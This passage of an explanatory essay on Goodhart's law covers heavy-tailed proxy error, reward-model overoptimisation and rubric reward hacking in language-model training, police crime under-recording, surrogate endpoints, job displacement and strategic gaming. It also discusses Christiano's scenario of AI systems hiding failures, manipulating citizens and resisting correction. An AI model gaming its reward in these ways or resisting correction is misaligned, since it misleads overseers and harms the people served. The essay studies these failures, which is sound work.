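| 10 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

When measurement errors are rare but huge, the ministry does best by funding about 500 programmes, because 400 of those are good and have exact scores. If it funds only those with the highest scores, the average score of the funded programmes rises from about 100 to about 950, while their average true effect falls from 1.7 to zero.

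A spot check could easily miss this problem. A random sample of 50 programmes has a 60% chance of containing no faulty scores, in which case the scores would match the true effects perfectly. Checking the 50 highest scorers instead would expose the problem.

### Light tails and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its centre. An error distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Normally distributed errors have light tails, while errors that follow a power law, where doubling x divides the probability by a fixed factor, have heavy tails.

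Suppose the ministry funds every programme that scores above a threshold t. A good programme with a true effect of 2 needs an error above t − 2 to pass, while a useless one with a true effect of 0 needs an error above t. The table shows how many times more likely the good programme is to pass.

| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error (average 1) | Power-law error, Pr(X > x) = 1/x² |
|---|---|---|---|
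| 10 | about 80 million | 7.4 | 1.56 |
| 100 | about 10⁸⁶ | 7.4 | 1.04 |

With normal error, raising the threshold increases the advantage of good programmes over useless ones. With exponential error, that advantage stays the same. With power-law error, it disappears, because almost every programme that scores above 100 does so through a very large error, and such errors put useless programmes above 100 nearly as often as good ones.

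Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind as their Theorem 5:

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

In words, as the threshold rises, the average outcome among the selected options returns to the average among all options. The theorem requires that:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite average;
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means that when two independent errors add up to something huge, almost always just one of them is huge;
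- V has a sufficiently thinner tail than X, so that tᵖ × Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1.

The name for this effect, "catastrophic Goodhart", is a little misleading, because the result is no worse than if nobody had selected. The outcome is catastrophic only if the average option is, or if the selection used a lot of resources.

Their Theorem 6 covers error with light tails. If the true value V and the error X are independent, V has a finite average and no upper limit, and Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) → 0 as t grows, then E[V | X + V > t], the average true value among options scoring above t, grows without limit. Normal error meets the condition on X, but exponential error doesn't, because its ratio stays the same however large t gets.

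Real outcomes usually have an upper limit. A health programme, for example, can't save more people than are ill. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for independent errors. If the errors are normally distributed, stricter selection moves the outcome towards the best possible value. If they follow a Laplace distribution, a two-sided version of the exponential, the outcome levels off somewhere above average. If they are heavy-tailed, the outcome returns to the average.

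These results all describe limits, but a real ministry has a finite list of programmes. The errors between 10 and 1,000 aren't strictly heavy-tailed, because they have a maximum. With astronomically many programmes, the ministry could set its threshold far enough above 1,000 to find good ones again. With only 10,000, it can't set the threshold that high, and the errors behave as if they were heavy-tailed over the whole range that matters.

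The tail of the outcome's distribution matters too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if both outcome and error follow power laws and the outcome has the thicker tail, the correlation between score and outcome approaches 1 among the top scores. If a few health programmes do a hundred times as much good as a typical one, most of the extreme scores may reflect real benefit rather than measurement error.

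Maier and colleagues order the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law by how thick the error's tail is relative to the outcome's. When the outcome has the thicker tail, optimisation stays useful. As the error's tail thickens, further optimisation becomes first useless (weak) and then harmful (strong). In the worst case, the expected outcome falls without limit. They call this catastrophic, a term Kwa and colleagues use for the much milder case in which the expected outcome returns to the average.

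This ordering is a useful guide, but it can fail when error and outcome are related. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors tend to fall on the worst options. Picking the highest scores then drives the outcome to its minimum, and faster when the error's tail is *thinner*.

Keeping only the highest-scoring options can backfire even when score and outcome are highly correlated. For errors with thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation across all options. Under this rule, a correlation of 0.9 would justify narrowing the options to about the top half, and 0.99 to the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This is a rough rule for a bad case, and with normally distributed errors the ministry could keep a much smaller fraction.

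### Why a penalty for change can fail

Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with high predicted scores. The reward model's score is the proxy. Since it is most reliable on answers like those it has seen, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting chatbot. Training then maximises

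E[U] − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new chatbot's answers have moved. For each answer the new chatbot gives, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is to give that answer than the starting one was, then average. If nothing has changed, KL is zero.

Kwa and colleagues consider a starting chatbot whose scores have a heavy tail, for example one where the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t². They prove that some policy (a way of choosing answers) achieves an average score as high as you like with a KL divergence from that chatbot as small as you like.

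| Answers made more common | Old probability | New probability | Gain in average score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those scoring above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | about 20 | 0.08 |
| Those scoring above 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | about 20 | 0.00015 |

The gain is the same in both rows, but the penalty in the second is about 500 times smaller, and it shrinks towards zero further out in the tail. The second chatbot behaves exactly like the old one 99,999 times in 100,000. Unless true quality also has a heavy tail, the company would see a huge rise in reward and a negligible penalty while its users got almost the same service as before.

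If scores have light tails, this trick doesn't work, because a large rise in the average score requires a large KL divergence. If the error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty can raise quality without limit.

The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues accept that training may not find them, and it is hard to see how ordinary training could reinforce an answer that the chatbot gives once in a trillion tries. A simpler method called best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, can't produce these policies. It makes any given answer at most n times more likely, whereas the second row of the table requires a ten-million-fold increase. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a related limit on the reward from best-of-n,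 for heavy tails somewhat thinner than a power law, and concludes that the method avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. This limits how much best-of-n can inflate the score, but doesn't ensure that the winning answer is good.

### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) with each model, and 16,000 chatbot-written texts with Starling. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so unlikely that using it 1% of the time would have required a KL of about 13 and raised average reward by about 0.02. These 2024 reward models therefore looked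 light-tailed, although no search can cover every possible text.

The shape of a tail is easy to misjudge. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of text from four language models with a classifier that scores from 0 to 1. All four models had light tails on a rescaled measure without an upper limit. On the original scale the tails had seemed very heavy because scores piled up near 1. Adding noise to one model also seemed to change its tail a lot in a pilot with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was thirty times smaller with 30,000 prompts. These results are a reason for caution about methods like *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which estimates the tail separately for each prompt from a limited set of answers and uses the estimate to decide how cautiously to select.

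The assumption that errors are independent of quality is more doubtful than the assumption that they are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point out that if both assumptions held, optimisation should not make quality fall, yet Gao and colleagues had already seen it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that answers with large errors also tend to be bad.

Even normally distributed errors can make the highest scores misleading if the size of the errors depends on the true effect. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true effects are standard normal. Programmes with true effects between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other programmes are scored exactly. The errors average zero whatever the true effect. But a score of 8 almost certainly belongs to a programme with a true effect between −1 and 1, because a true effect of 8 is extremely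 rare. As the selection threshold rises, the average true effect of the selected programmes goes to 0.

Gui and colleagues show that picking the highest-scoring options can be worse than choosing at random if the worst options have the noisiest scores. In one of their simulations, the proxy ranked options correctly about 83% of the time, but selecting heavily on it still lowered the outcome.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for where the trouble starts when answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose right answers score higher on average, by a gap D, but the scores of wrong answers have a standard deviation larger by S. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly

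n = exp(D² / 2S²).

If D is 1, that happens at about 23 answers when S is 0.4 and at about 270,000 when S is 0.2, so a modest difference in spread determines whether a company would ever notice the problem.

### How overoptimisation curves look in practice

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human and called its score the gold score. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and optimised against those. The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of KL, the gold score followed

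d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. By the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Having chosen this formula from data up to n = 1,000, they used it to predict results up to n = 60,000, and the prediction held.

Larger reward models and more data raised the peak. In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty helped no more than stopping early would have, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

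Regression to the mean can't explain the fall, because the gold score would have kept rising if the errors were independent and normal. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, the model overrates very long answers because longer answers tended to be better in that data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

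Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the height of the peak grows very slowly, as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. They derive the same law from a simple model in which someone picks among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons, much like the ministry with its pilots.

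Other recent experiments replace the reward model with a language model that marks each answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the marker, and had three much stronger models check the marks. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that all three checkers rejected. In medicine, that share rose from 39% to 65%, so by the end most of the apparent progress was marking error. With a stronger marker, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both markers made the same kinds of systematic mistake, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

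In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it on a separate set of medical questions. The score from the marker used in training climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger marker peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, so the last 360 steps made the model worse. In science, the stronger marker's score fell 22 points from its peak. If the training marker had only been too generous by a fixed amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together.

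Best-of-n has a much better record. Gui and colleagues examined 65 pairings of a task with a reward model, using 32 answers per prompt, and found that failures among the top-ranked answers were rare and occurred only in coding tasks. In a separate test on maths problems with 256 answers each, none of their four reward models showed a clear decline when given the question. When they withheld the question from one model, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points.

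These results don't show that larger n is safe, since a defect in the top thousandth of answers hardly shows until n reaches the hundreds. But the contrast with the rubric experiments makes sense, because best-of-n can only pick from the errors that a fixed model produces. Training changes the model, so errors that earn high scores become more common in the next round.

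## Changing the record without changing the outcome

A deployed system affects the world and people respond to it, so new errors can appear long after the proxy was tested. Officers may stop recording some crimes. A drug may remove a warning sign without treating the disease. A jobseeker may take a vacancy that somebody else would have filled, and a borrower may learn which criteria a lender's software uses. In each case, the proxy U improves without improving the aggregate outcome V, and detecting this requires a different kind of observation.

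### Recording fewer of the same crimes

A police count sits at the end of a chain, and two things can lower it:

crimes committed → crimes reported → crimes recorded ← pressure to show a fall

Suppose residents report 1,000 crimes and officers record 500 of them. The next year, residents again report 1,000, but officers record only 400. Recorded crime has fallen by 20%, even though no crimes were prevented. At this lower recording rate of 40%, reports could rise to 1,250 before recorded crime returned to 500.

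Something similar seems to have happened in England and Wales. Statisticians there can compare police records with the Crime Survey, which also covers crimes that victims never reported. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found*, the police recorded 87 comparable offences for every 100 in the survey in 2006–07, and only 70 five years later. Relative to the survey, recorded crime had fallen by about 20%, as in the invented example. The statisticians suspected that recording standards had slipped, and their analysis helped persuade the regulator to withdraw the police figures' official accreditation.

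Inspectors from HMIC, the police inspectorate, then examined more than 8,000 reports of crime, according to HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*. HMIC's *Crime Recording* (2014) estimated that police had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 crimes that officers had recorded and then cancelled, and found that 664 of the cancellations were wrong.

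The inspectors looked for dishonest manipulation but found relatively little hard evidence of it, and mainly blamed poor supervision and officers who didn't know the rules. But several forces admitted that chasing targets had distorted their recording in the past, and Channel 4 News (2014) reported that a fifth of the 8,600 officers and staff in the inspectorate's survey had recently felt pressure not to record certain crimes. Carelessness can make a count very inaccurate when all the incentives favor errors in the same direction.

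The error then reversed. Before the inspectors had finished, the UK Government warned that better recording might raise the figures even if crime did not rise. In the year to March 2023, police recorded 193 comparable crimes for every 100 in the survey, up from 68 ten years earlier. Anyone who judged the police by recorded crime would have thought they were failing badly.

Better recording can't be the whole explanation. Inspectors estimated that forces recorded 80.5% of reported crimes in 2014 and 92.4% by 2021–22, which would raise the count by about 15%, but the ratio of recorded crime to the survey estimate nearly tripled. The Office for Statistics Regulation lists other possible causes, including reports from third parties, lower response rates to the survey and police recording crimes unnecessarily. The effect of unnecessary recording looks small, since HMICFRS's *How effectively do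 the police record crime?*, from the same inspectorate under its later name, estimates that 2.3% of recorded crimes should not have been recorded. The survey may therefore have drifted too, so an independent measure also needs checking.

To tell a real fall in crime from an apparent one, evaluators need a count that the people under pressure don't control, such as a victim survey. Hospital records are another, because a stabbing victim needs treatment whatever the police write down. Researchers at Cardiff University found that violence-related visits to emergency departments followed roughly the same trends as the survey, while police-recorded violence did not. In 2023 police records of knife crime rose by 7%, while hospital admissions for assault with a sharp object fell by 2%. Admissions cover only the worst injuries, so the two needn't match exactly, but the difference should lead evaluators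 to ask whether knife crime really rose.

Murder is also hard to hide or reclassify. This mattered in Washington, DC, where the Trump administration accused the police of "cooking the books". *Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data* (2025) cites experts who said that violent crime had fallen in recent years and that the murder figures in particular were "very reliable". In December the Republican-led House Oversight Committee accused the police chief of pressing subordinates to lower the figures artificially. One alleged method was to downgrade assault with a deadly weapon to "endangerment with a firearm", according to FOX 5 DC's *House Oversight Committee report raises allegations about MPD crime data*. The Associated Press (2025) reported that a separate investigation by the US attorney had found a significant number of misclassified reports, and that neither inquiry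 found grounds for criminal charges. The committee's Democratic staff replied in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) that the drop in crime was real. In a committee press release (2026), the Republican chairman welcomed reports that several police officials had received termination notices over the data.

Both sides could be right, although they argued as if only one could be. Officers can underreport crime in a city where crime really is falling, and the record then improves by more than the outcome does. The murder count is good evidence of whether crime is falling, but it is little help in estimating how much the other figures exaggerate the fall.

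A patrol-planning system could exploit the same weakness without anyone pressuring it to, because officers record crime where they patrol. Suppose an extra patrol prevents one burglary and finds three drug offences. Recorded crime rises by two, so a system trained to lower it will send the patrol somewhere officers see less crime, even though every record in its database may be accurate.

### Treating the symptom

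Sometimes the record is perfectly accurate and the trouble lies in what it measures. Doctors in the 1980s knew that people who had many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. They also had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and many prescribed them to prevent deaths. The causal picture might have been this one instead:

extra heartbeats ← damaged heart → death

In medicine, a surrogate outcome is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. A drug that changes only the surrogate does not improve that outcome.

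The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs reduced deaths. Its design favored the drugs. Patients first tried them openly, and only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed entered the main comparison, so every patient in it already counted as a success on the surrogate measure. The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to keep taking a drug or to take a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months.

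| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs caused roughly 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients in under a year. They were meant to prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but 43 patients on the drugs died that way, compared with 16 on the placebo.

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for Surrogate End Points*, named this pattern the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates*, traces it to three causes:

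- the treatment affects the outcome by another path, as when a drug that suppresses harmless beats also provokes fatal ones;
- something else, such as heart damage, drives both surrogate and outcome;
- the treatment improves the surrogate in people for whom it doesn't matter.

The last is easy to miss in an average. If 900 patients have harmless extra beats and 100 have dangerous ones, a drug could remove 10 beats an hour from each of the 900 and add 20 for each of the 100. The average would fall by 7, but all 100 patients with dangerous beats would be worse off. This can't easily explain the heart trial, because the researchers had checked that the drug reduced each patient's extra beats before assigning anyone to a group. A direct harmful effect of the drug is a better explanation.

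Correlations don't chain together as reliably as people expect. Manheim gives the example of basketball, where height helps and so does coordination, yet very tall people tend to be less coordinated than moderately tall ones. There is an exact condition. If a treatment has correlation a with the surrogate, and the surrogate has correlation b with the outcome, the treatment's correlation with the outcome can be as low as

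ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If a and b are both 0.7, which most people would call strong, this is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02. Two positive links guarantee a positive result only when a² + b² is greater than 1.

To tell a real gain from an apparent one, someone has to assign the action at random and count the outcome itself in both groups. More data on the surrogate, however accurate, isn't enough. Neither is more historical evidence that the surrogate and the outcome move together, because doctors collected that evidence before anyone was trying to change the surrogate. A learned system has the same problem on a larger scale. The heart researchers had a handful of drugs to consider, while a system that searches thousands of ways to improve a blood reading or a stress score has thousands of chances to find one that also does harm by another route.

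### Helping one person at another's expense

A treatment that also affects untreated people can mislead even a randomised trial, and job placement is the standard case:

help with applications → helped jobseeker gets the vacancy → another jobseeker doesn't

Take two similar towns, each with 100 jobseekers and 40 vacancies. One town helps half its jobseekers, chosen at random.

| Group | Jobseekers | Found work |
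|---|---|---|
| Helped | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Not helped, same town | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Other town, nobody helped | 100 | 40 (40%) |

An ordinary trial inside the first town compares 50% with 30% and measures a gain of 20 percentage points. Total employment is still 40 in both towns, because 10 of those points are a real benefit to the people who got help and the other 10 are a loss to those who didn't.

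In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested whether helping some jobseekers find work takes jobs from others. Their experiment covered a job placement programme for young, educated jobseekers in 235 local labour markets in France. The researchers randomly chose whether none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the eligible jobseekers in each market would be offered help, then randomly chose who would get the offers. They could then compare jobseekers who were not offered help in markets where many others were with jobseekers in markets where nobody was.

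After eight months, unemployed young people randomly assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But the gains faded, and they seem to have come partly from jobs that eligible jobseekers who got no help would otherwise have had. The losses to these jobseekers were clearest in weak labour markets and where they competed mainly with other educated workers. Overall, the researchers found very little net benefit, though they would have reported a success if they had run the trial only within markets.

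Software that recommends jobs might make this worse by sending everyone to the same vacancies, or better by spreading them out. There is evidence for both. In Denmark, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022) gave jobseekers vacancy information and suggested occupations through an online dashboard, and varied the share of jobseekers who received it by region. Where fewer than half received it, recipients' earnings and working hours rose by about 9% over the next year. At higher shares, recipients hindered each other by applying for similar vacancies.

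*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) reports a better result from France. The experiment involved about 1.2 million jobseekers and 100,000 workplaces, and the system pointed people towards employers that were likely to hire. Encouragement to use it raised women's job-finding rate by 2%. Some people moved their search out of crowded occupations, which left more room for those who stayed. The researchers estimate that this outweighed the extra competition elsewhere, so total job-finding rose. That estimate relies on a model of how jobseekers affect each other, so it is less certain than the direct comparison. Still, the study shows that displacement isn't inevitable and depends on whether the system creates matches that would not have happened or only changes who gets the job.

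Evaluators need to compare total employment across markets with different shares of users, counting people the system never touched. A company that measures only its own users can't see the loss among non-users. A programme that doesn't change the total could still be worth having if it moves jobs to people who need them more, but its supporters should then defend it on those grounds and not claim that it raises employment.

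### When people learn the rule

A score can also stop working because the people it measures find out how it works. Suppose a lender predicts income from how people use their phones:

income → phone use → predicted income → loan

Once borrowers know the rule, the loan gives them a reason to change their phone use, and they can do that without earning more.

A little algebra shows when this matters. Let x be the number of calls a person makes, in some convenient unit, and let the score be βx, where β is the weight the lender puts on calls. Each point of score is worth 1 to the borrower, and making m extra units of calls costs ½cm², where c says how inconvenient the extra calls are for that person. The best choice is

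m = β/c, which raises the score by β²/c.

If everyone has the same c, every score rises by the same amount, and the lender can subtract it. The damage comes from differences in c. Suppose calls have a weight of 2 and there are two borrowers, Ann with x = 5 and Ben with x = 6.

| Weight on calls | Ann's score (c = 1) | Ben's score (c = 4) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, rule secret | 10 | 12 | Ben |
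| 2, rule known | 14 | 13 | Ann |
| 1, rule known | 6 | 6.25 | Ben |

Ann overtakes Ben because she has more time to make pointless calls. Halving the weight on calls cuts the distortion to a quarter and restores the right order. But the lender then uses less of the information in the calls, so the best rule for borrowers who know the rule differs from the best rule for those who don't.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) turned this reasoning into a method in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* and tested it in a large field experiment in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers paid them to change particular behaviours to estimate how hard each one was to fake. They then offered participants money if the software classified them as, for example, high-income, and told some of them exactly what rule it used. When participants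 knew the rule, rules that accounted for the difficulty of faking classified them better than standard ones. The rewards were small, so borrowers who badly need a loan might go to more trouble than these estimates suggest.

Changing behaviour in response to a metric isn't always gaming. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for asking them. If asking questions helps students learn, the marks do some good. But if students ask more and learn more because they are keen, the marks will produce a lot of questions and possibly a worse lesson. The number of questions rises in both cases, so the teacher needs to test what the class has learnt before and after the marks begin. The lender could survey borrowers' actual incomes, or look at their repayments, and compare people who know the rule with people who don't.

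### Christiano's argument about easy measurement

None of these routes requires machine learning, and most are older than computers. But in *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning will make them much more common. Part I of the essay describes how society could go badly wrong without any AI system attacking anyone.

The argument starts by contrasting persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. To persuade Bob, a campaigner can try many approaches and keep whichever works, or predict his reactions and search for the message that wins him over. Either method works for any goal that somebody can measure quickly. Someone helping Bob decide gets no quick result showing whether the help was any good, so they have to understand why their advice should lead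 to something better. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between raising reported life satisfaction and helping people live well.

People already find it easier to pursue goals they can measure than goals they can't. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies, and it adds to institutions' existing preference for measurable goals. Society will try to harness machine learning with proxies, and these will work for a time. A police system that aims for fewer complaints and a greater reported sense of security will at first reach these targets partly by making people safer. Eventually, Christiano thinks, it will reach them by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens.

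Christiano expects noticing and fixing the proxy to work "for a while". But as the world becomes more complicated, unaided human reasoning can no longer keep up, and people have to fix proxies by trial and error, which needs a measurable target of its own. People really do get richer during this period, so there may never be a point when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". In the discussion below the essay, he said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and the story describes how things might go if they don't.

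Tobias Baumann objected there that organisations have always chased what is easy to measure. He also argued that the weakness is specific to current machine learning, since a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano largely accepted the second point. He said he was describing what was most likely to go wrong, and that AI doesn't have to be biased towards what is easy to measure. He added that overcoming this bias would in some real sense require solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want.

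Developments since 2019 have helped Baumann's side somewhat. Developers now train models on the judgements of people and other models, so a goal no longer has to be easy to count. The difficulty now lies in getting good judgements. In the medical training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weaker judge ended up giving rewards mostly because of its own mistakes, while the stronger one made far fewer mistakes. Better judges narrow Christiano's gap only as far as they understand the question, and he is worried about questions that nobody understands well enough.

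Another objection is that people notice absurd answers. In *The Diet Problem* (1990), George Dantzig, who invented a famous method for solving optimisation problems, describes using an early computer to plan his own diet. The resulting diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, got 200 bouillon cubes a day, and gave up after some more rounds. Donald Hobson made a similar point about crime in reply to Christiano. He argued that a system told to reduce crime rates might make the report forms longer, but humans would soon notice, and the system would have to go through many such corrections before it found a trick they couldn't see.

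Dantzig could decline to drink the vinegar because his computer only made suggestions, but a system that already runs the patrols has acted before anyone looks. Hobson's example also contains the reply to it. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to lower reported crime without preventing any, and reviewers can recognise 900 of them. After enough corrections, only the 100 they can't recognise remain, and reviewers find nothing wrong with the system. Whether this does any harm depends on how those 100 compare with actually preventing crime, which the argument leaves open. If each of them is ineffective or expensive, the corrections will have pushed the system into preventing crime. Christiano's case needs some of them to be cheap and effective, which seems more likely the more capable the system is.

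Rohin Shah expected the problem in Part I to get solved by default, because people will also use AI to improve their own reasoning. Carl Shulman thought the halfway world was unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI will immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, while people who have lost the power to do that will soon lose control altogether. The commenter SoerenMind answered that a system which is only somewhat aligned may aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, so the plan works best if people can check its solutions. The disagreement seems to depend mainly on how hard that checking is. AI help should solve the problem where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, but where checking is as hard as the original question, people will have to judge the helper by a proxy too.

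The story is catastrophic only if society can't turn back. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Clarke (2020) suggests several reasons it might not be able to. Firms and governments will fear losing to rivals, people who profit will lobby against change, and the evidence will look good because the systems are optimising the statistics people would consult. Later on, society may have forgotten how to manage without the systems, and the systems may resist. Shah thought the last two reasons accounted for most of the difficulty. A comment under the 2019 essay quotes Christiano as saying more recently that AI systems seeking power against people's wishes are "the main way the problem is locked in".

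This concession is important because it means the gap between easy and hard measurement isn't enough to cause permanent disaster. If the systems don't resist correction, people can keep correcting the mistakes they make with bad metrics, as the police in England and Wales did after 2014, though those mistakes can still do a lot of harm in the meantime.

Clarke's own precedent from policing is CompStat, a system that US departments use to track crime and hold commanders to account. Officers under-reported crimes to improve their figures, and he thinks the pressure may have left cities less safe than they would otherwise have been. According to a podcast he cites, reported crime in New York fell 80%, while officers in interviews put the true fall at about 40%. If both figures are right, crime did fall, but by about half as much as reported. The figures don't show whether CompStat helped, since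 other reforms began at the same time and nobody could observe New York without it.

Clarke also noted that people eventually caught the CompStat tampering, and worried that a machine would be harder to catch. Shah disagreed, arguing that machine learning systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing officials one at a time need not make an institution more opaque. Clarke accepted much of this but thought that institutions built out of AI might have quite different structures, which outsiders could struggle to follow. Shah's point is a good one for a single patrol system. An inspector can rerun last year's decisions with one input changed, which nobody can do with a police commander, though the inspector still has to guess which input to change.

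## What happens to the features an objective leaves out

An inspector who has to guess where a system is doing damage should start with the features its objective leaves out. If the objective covers only some of the things that matter, and all of them draw on the same limited money, time or attention, a thorough search for the highest score will take resources from the omitted features until they have none left. This happens even when every figure in the objective is accurate and nobody falsifies the records or tries to game the system.

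The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is a problem if people care about one of them. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell did not specify how often this happens or which extreme to expect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) answered both questions for a simple model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

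### Why omitted features fall to their lowest level

Their model describes the state of the world by L numbers, one for each feature people care about. A feature can be a part of life, such as health or safety, or the well-being of one group of people. The model has four parts:

- The aggregate outcome V depends on all L features and rises with each of them.
- The proxy U depends on only J of the features, where J is less than L, and rises with each of those.
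- A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states s are possible. C rises with every feature, so more of anything uses up more of the resource.
- Each feature has a lower bound, the worst it can get.

V, U and C are continuous, meaning they have no sudden jumps. The system starts in some possible state and moves through other possible states, and U approaches its highest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route, so their results don't depend on how the system searches.

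Their Theorem 1 is that if the search settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. The proof is short:

1. Suppose some omitted feature ended above its lower bound.
2. Lower it slightly. This frees some of the resource, and U stays the same because U doesn't depend on that feature.
3. Use the freed resource to raise one of the features in the proxy, if only by a tiny amount.
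4. The new state is possible and has a higher U than the supposed final state.
5. But the search ends at the highest possible U, so the supposed final state can't have been the end.

Under these assumptions, a system that maximises U always sets the omitted features to their lowest possible values, whereas Russell says only that such systems "often" set them to extreme values. The size of the gain in step 3 makes no difference, because the system will give up any amount of an omitted feature for the smallest improvement in a feature that U includes.

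The proof does not use V, so omitted features fall to their lower bounds whether or not anyone values them. If the omitted feature is paperwork that nobody reads, minimising it is efficient. The proof also applies to proxies that have no value of their own. Suppose a clinic cares only about how well patients recover but scores doctors on appointments completed, because the two rose together in past records. If careful treatment and extra appointments compete for the same hours, maximising appointments pushes careful treatment to its minimum, and the correlation between appointments and recovery disappears.

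This requires competition for a shared resource, though. If careful treatment took no time, cutting it in step 2 would not free the clinic to add appointments.

### A recommender with four features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value V is the sum of the four. The squares of the four features can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, quality is harder and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers set U to revenue plus quality.

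The theorems require a constraint that rises with every feature, but a square rises only for values of zero or more. Cutting diversity from −1 to −2, for instance, would use up more room instead of freeing it. Setting every lower bound in the example to 0 fixes this.

Suppose the system begins with revenue and quality at 2 and diversity and well-being at 5. The squares of these values add up to 58, which is below the allowed total. The system raises revenue and quality together, and cuts diversity and well-being only once it reaches that total.

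| Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy U | True value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
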